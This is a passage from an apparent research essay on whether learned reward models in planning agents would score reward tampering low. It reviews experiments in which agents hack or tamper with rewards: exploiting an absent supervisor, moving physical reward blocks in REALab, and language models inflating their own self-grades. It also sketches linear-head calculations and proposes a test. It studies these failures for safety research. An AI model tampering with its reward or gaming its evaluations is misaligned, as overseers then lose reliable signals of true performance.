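In Absent Supervisor, nine of the ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues call this reward hacking, but by their definition hacking raises the observed reward, which also stayed low in these runs. They take the low observed reward as a sign that the model predicted the true reward inaccurately. The agents may therefore have been following bad predictions rather than exploiting the missing supervisor.

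A linear head shows how a missing supervisor could spoil the predictions. The supervisor was present throughout training, so its feature was always on, like the head's constant term. If every step has a fixed penalty, gradient descent from zero splits that penalty equally between the supervisor's feature and the constant term. When the supervisor disappears, the prediction loses half the penalty. With ten supervisors, the lost fraction would be 10/11. When the researchers tried ten supervisors with the filter switched on, the filter caught hacks less consistently and the predicted rewards were far from the correct ones, even though the change was purely visual. Their networks aren't linear, so the linear case offers only a possible explanation.

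The same thing could happen in the warehouse if the developers charged the robot 0.1 per step for energy. If an indicator light was on throughout the log and goes out when the robot halts the camera program, the head would leave out half the charge and predict a reward 0.05 too high at every tampered step. A missing familiar feature, like a new one, can therefore make the head score an unfamiliar state wrongly.

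In Tomato Watering, the observed reward rose well above what the agent could earn by actually watering the tomatoes, while true performance fell. The researchers caution that they can't fairly compare this result with the filter's, because in this task the filter uses a world model that the bucket doesn't affect. The bucket also makes failure look like success, as the photograph in front of the warehouse camera did, so the result has little bearing on the dispute.

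The result for Ant is less reassuring than the average suggests. Agents with frozen models collected about 2.7 times as much observed reward as agents with the filter, presumably because they set off the faulty sensor more. The frozen model's predicted return followed this inflated reward rather than true performance, even though its training data would almost never have included the bonus. In one run, the predicted return rose far above anything the ant could truly earn, while true performance collapsed. Training had found behaviour that the frozen model greatly overrated, as we would expect from the argument about search. But these returns are totals for whole episodes, so they don't show whether the model overrated the sensor fault itself or other behaviour.

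### The switch in Rocks and Diamonds

Rocks and Diamonds is the most similar of the seven to the warehouse, because the agent can change the observed reward for an outcome without improving the outcome. A diamond in the goal area gives a reward of 1 per step, and a rock gives −1. After the agent uses the switch, the observed reward for a rock becomes +10. The frozen model's training data did not include the switch, yet agents trained on the model's predictions did as well as agents trained on the true reward.

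The training data apparently contained nothing like the register. The reward model's inputs showed rocks and diamonds, whose positions fully explained the reward, and no display of the reward signal that it could have relied on instead. The result is therefore probably weaker evidence than it looks that a reward model scores tampering low.

Let $d$ be 1 if a diamond is in the goal area, and $k$ be 1 if a rock is. The logged reward is $d-k$, so the linear head learns weights of 1 for $d$ and −1 for $k$. The switch is a silent feature. If its starting weight is close to zero, the head still scores a rock at about −1 after the agent uses the switch.

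Now add a display $g$ that shows the current reward, on the same scale as the other features. Gradient descent from zero finds

$$\hat r=\tfrac13 d-\tfrac13 k+\tfrac23 g.$$

This fits the training data just as well. But with the switch on, a rock makes the display read 10, and the head outputs $-\tfrac13+\tfrac{20}{3}$, or about 6.3. A diamond still scores 1. So adding the display to the safe version could reverse the result.

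The margin for error was also large. The predicted reward for a rock would have to rise from −1 to above 0 before adding a rock was worthwhile, and above 1 before a rock was worth more than a diamond. By contrast, the warehouse robot starts tampering if its head's output is 2/15 too high.

### How far the result reaches

The hacked states in the gridworlds differ little from the training data, since only a switch, a bucket or an extra cell is new. In the robot tasks, the reward model has to extrapolate further, because random movements rarely produce fast running. But the reward for running increases linearly with speed, and Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions well. That may be why a model trained on random movements was good enough.

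Reacher shows a different limitation. The small region is meant to represent a button that lets the robot tamper with its reward. The model receives the joint angles, their velocities and the target's position, none of which records how long the tip has been in the region, so it can't distinguish step 15 of holding the button from step 1. It predicts an ordinary reward because it can't detect the tampering, so this result is not evidence of how a head that can detect tampering would score it.

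Several of the other hacks are not tampering. The +5 cell in Box Moving is a reward in the wrong place, and the supervisor's absence is a gap in enforcement. In Ant and HalfCheetah, the sensor fails as a side effect of running in a certain way.

The agents also differ from the warehouse robot, which is a planner. They use DDQN and TD3, two standard methods that learn from past transitions which actions lead to reward. The frozen model scores only what the agents happen to try, so the search it is exposed to is much weaker than a planner's.

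Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for the filter, but it assumes a good answer to the question at issue. It says that the filter rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated returns of the policies being compared. If the estimates use the true dynamics and enough rollouts,

$$\epsilon\;\le\;\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^n\epsilon_Q,$$

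where $n$ is the length of the rollouts, and $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors that the reward model and the value function make on any state and action. That includes tampered states. Most of the gridworld experiments use $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$. If the reward model is wrong by 1 in a single tampered state, the bound on $\epsilon$ is at least 15.7, so it guarantees rejection only when the true return falls by more than 31.4. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 20, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The researchers say that a small $\epsilon$ is not certain in general, and that the bound is conservative because errors shared by the two copies largely cancel.

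### Reward heads inside planning agents

No published study appears to have measured how the reward head of a Dreamer-, MuZero- or TD-MPC-type agent scores a tampered state. Some recent studies measure reward predictions under other unfamiliar conditions, but they don't isolate the reward head.

The closest experiment is in *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Dreamer-type agents on four simulated movement tasks, with five runs per task. In each run, the world model predicted 50 steps ahead from 1,000 starting states. The researchers then carried out the same actions in the real environment and compared the rewards. When the model updated its latent state from real observations along the way, it predicted rewards accurately. Without those updates, it systematically overestimated them. The researchers plot this overestimate over time but don't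 give a single summary figure.

The results suggest a cause that has little to do with the reward head. Simulations that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards latent states that were common in training, and in these tasks the common states often seemed to have high reward. An ensemble's disagreement about the next latent state started high but soon fell to its normal level, even though the predicted body positions were still wrong.

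In the warehouse robot's case, a simulation could begin at the keyboard and drift into the latent state of a full shelf. The head would then output 1, the correct reward for a full shelf. If this happened on five of the 15 tampered steps and the head output 0 on the rest, the plan would total 5 and beat the deliveries. A penalty for disagreement about the next state might miss the problem. Berger and colleagues describe the evidence for the drift as observational, and they didn't report reward errors separately for familiar and unfamiliar starting states.

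*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) offers a way to separate the two sources of error. If the head is Lipschitz with constant $L$, then

$$|\text{predicted reward}-\text{true reward}|\;\le\;L\,\|\hat z-z\|+\epsilon_R,$$

where $\hat z$ is the simulated latent state, $z$ is the correct one, and $\epsilon_R$ is the head's largest error when it receives the correct state. The first term can grow much faster over a plan. If each simulated step adds the same amount of error to the latent state, the errors over 15 steps add up to 120 times that amount, while the head's own error counts 15 times. A test that only compares predicted and actual returns could therefore blame the head for the world model's mistakes.

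*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) has the same problem. Domberg and Schildbach trained DreamerV3 agents, then changed the environment while the agents were acting. When they increased gravity by 50 percent, a simulated walker fell to its knees and the error in its predicted rewards over the next 16 steps clearly rose. The error also rose sharply when they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow. In both cases the world model was still predicting the old physics, so the reward head may have correctly scored a future that the world model got wrong. When they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick, its reward error fell slightly.

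Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, show that ordinary validation may not reveal how a learned model will behave when a planner uses it. They trained a Dreamer-type model on 872 human-piloted episodes of a spacecraft-landing game. The planner sampled 384 action sequences at a time and scored them 25 steps ahead, using the learned reward head and a penalty for predicted termination. In one run, the planner's average return peaked at 153 and later collapsed, while the model's error on held-out data kept falling. Other runs with the same data and settings didn't collapse. The researchers computed 108 statistics from the model and the logged data, but none reliably predicted which runs would collapse. This supports the worry that reward heads from different runs can behave differently, although the reward head may not have caused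 the collapse.

Reward predictions can also be accurate when a planner uses them. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three seeds and ten episodes per seed. The agent had trained on that task, so the result doesn't show how accurate the predictions are in unfamiliar states. By contrast, *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a learned simulation of a ten-player battle game that gives too much reward to the policy trained inside it, and finds that this exploitation can't be detected from inside the simulation.

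Other studies measure different parts of the agent. *Tape* (2026) reports that a DreamerV3-style model had a one-step prediction error of 0.15 under unfamiliar rules and 0.12 under familiar ones, but this is general prediction error, not reward error. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) finds that agents can earn high rewards even when their simulated latent states are wrong after a few steps. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) finds that MuZero's model predicts the value of unfamiliar policies poorly. A theoretical analysis in *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) leaves out reward error on the grounds that developers usually know the reward function. That assumption is common and may help explain why so few people have measured the reward predictor.

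### Agents that tamper after tampering has paid

There is more evidence about whether agents learn to tamper when they can do so during training. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which the agent's intended task is to collect apples. The reward channel is made of physical objects. A pair of blocks stores the reward as the difference between their positions along one axis, so the agent can change its reward by moving a block.

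An ordinary reinforcement learning agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice about the value of each action and tried to maximise that value one step at a time. It mostly gathered apples, but if it came close enough to a block to change the reading immediately, it picked up the block.

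These agents learned from the readings of blocks they had already moved. The ordinary agent's behaviour therefore shows what a policy learns after tampering has been rewarded, not how a reward head scores tampering beforehand. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent that learns only from previously collected data may have no opportunity to tamper. That protects the training data, but a planner trained on it could still choose to tamper once it starts acting.

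Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, ran a similar experiment with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and graded its own answer. In one condition the grade was the training reward, so the model was rewarded every time it gave itself a high grade and didn't need to extrapolate. In another, the researchers ignored the grade and rewarded the answer's true quality. On summarisation, grades exceeded true quality by about 0.92 on a scale of 0 to 1 when they determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. With its own grades as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B earned about 0.95 on this task while its true score stayed near 0.05.

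*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave agents an explicit action for tampering with a reward that levels off once a need is satisfied. In a door-unlocking puzzle, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with that action available and in 71 of 80 without it. These agents, too, could tamper and receive the reward while learning. Bengio and colleagues cite Denison and colleagues (2024) as evidence that advanced language models can carry out weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios, but this also concerns what models do rather than what a reward head predicts.

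### A direct test

Researchers could start by adding a reward display to Rocks and Diamonds. They would train the reward model in the safe version with the display visible, freeze it, and then introduce the switch. Opryshko and colleagues report that their experiments in this environment took about one day on a single graphics processor, so this test should need little compute.

A fuller version would use a simulated warehouse and a Dreamer- or TD-MPC-type agent. During training, a monitor would show the register, but the robot couldn't write to it. The researchers would then freeze the reward and value heads, connect the keyboard, and write to the register themselves. They would encode the resulting observations and record what the heads output. This avoids relying on the world model to predict the keyboard's effects, which it may not be able to do because the keyboard never worked during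 training.

Testing the planner as well would require a world model that predicts the effect of typing. The experimenters could train one on recordings of register writes with the rewards removed, while training the reward head only on ordinary deliveries. These recordings might change how the encoder represents the register, so it would be worth measuring the heads with and without them.

The main result would be the margin between the scores of tampering and the best ordinary plan. The researchers should report the reward and value heads' contributions separately, since either could determine the ranking. They should also stage some comparison states:

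- the robot types on a disconnected keyboard, and the register stays at 0;
- a fault puts a 1 in the register above an empty shelf, while the robot stands idle;
- the shelf is full, but a fault leaves the register at 0.

If the head's score depends only on how strange the scene is, the disconnected keyboard should score about the same as tampering. If the score depends on the register, the fault that produces a 1 should score high even though the robot has done nothing unusual. The score for the full shelf with a 0 in the register would show how much the box contributes.

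The researchers would repeat all this with many random seeds, several encodings of the register, and different numbers of rewarded tasks. Twenty seeds would be a reasonable start, but even if all 20 heads scored tampering low, that result would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with up to about 14 percent of heads trained this way scoring it high.

The arguments make different predictions:

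| Argument | Predicted score for tampering | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Underdetermination, if it makes scores arbitrary | High with some seeds and low with others | The random seed |
| Shared features | Proportional to the register's share of the credit | The register's scale, a one-step delay, or more kinds of task |
| Smoothness | Close to the idle score if only a digit changes, and often near the average reward if the whole scene is strange | How far tampering moves the latent state |
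| Simplicity | High if the register explains past rewards more briefly than the tasks do | More kinds of task, or an encoder that already represents how computers work |
| Search | No change for a given state, but a larger overestimate for the winning plan | The number of plans the planner considers |

The arguments from features and simplicity both predict that tampering will score higher as the number of tasks grows. Changing the scale of the register in the latent state would help distinguish them. With one task, making the register's value a third as large should reduce its share of the credit from 0.5 to 0.1 if the features argument is right. The rescaling would hardly change the length of a description of the register, so a head biased toward the shortest explanation should give tampering about the same score as before.

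The last step would be to let the planner search and record which plan it selects. Suppose tampering makes up one in a thousand of the unfamiliar plans. If it also makes up about one in a thousand of the unfamiliar plans that the planner selects, the head has no particular tendency to overrate it. If the planner selects it much more often than that, the comparison states should help to show whether the register is the reason.
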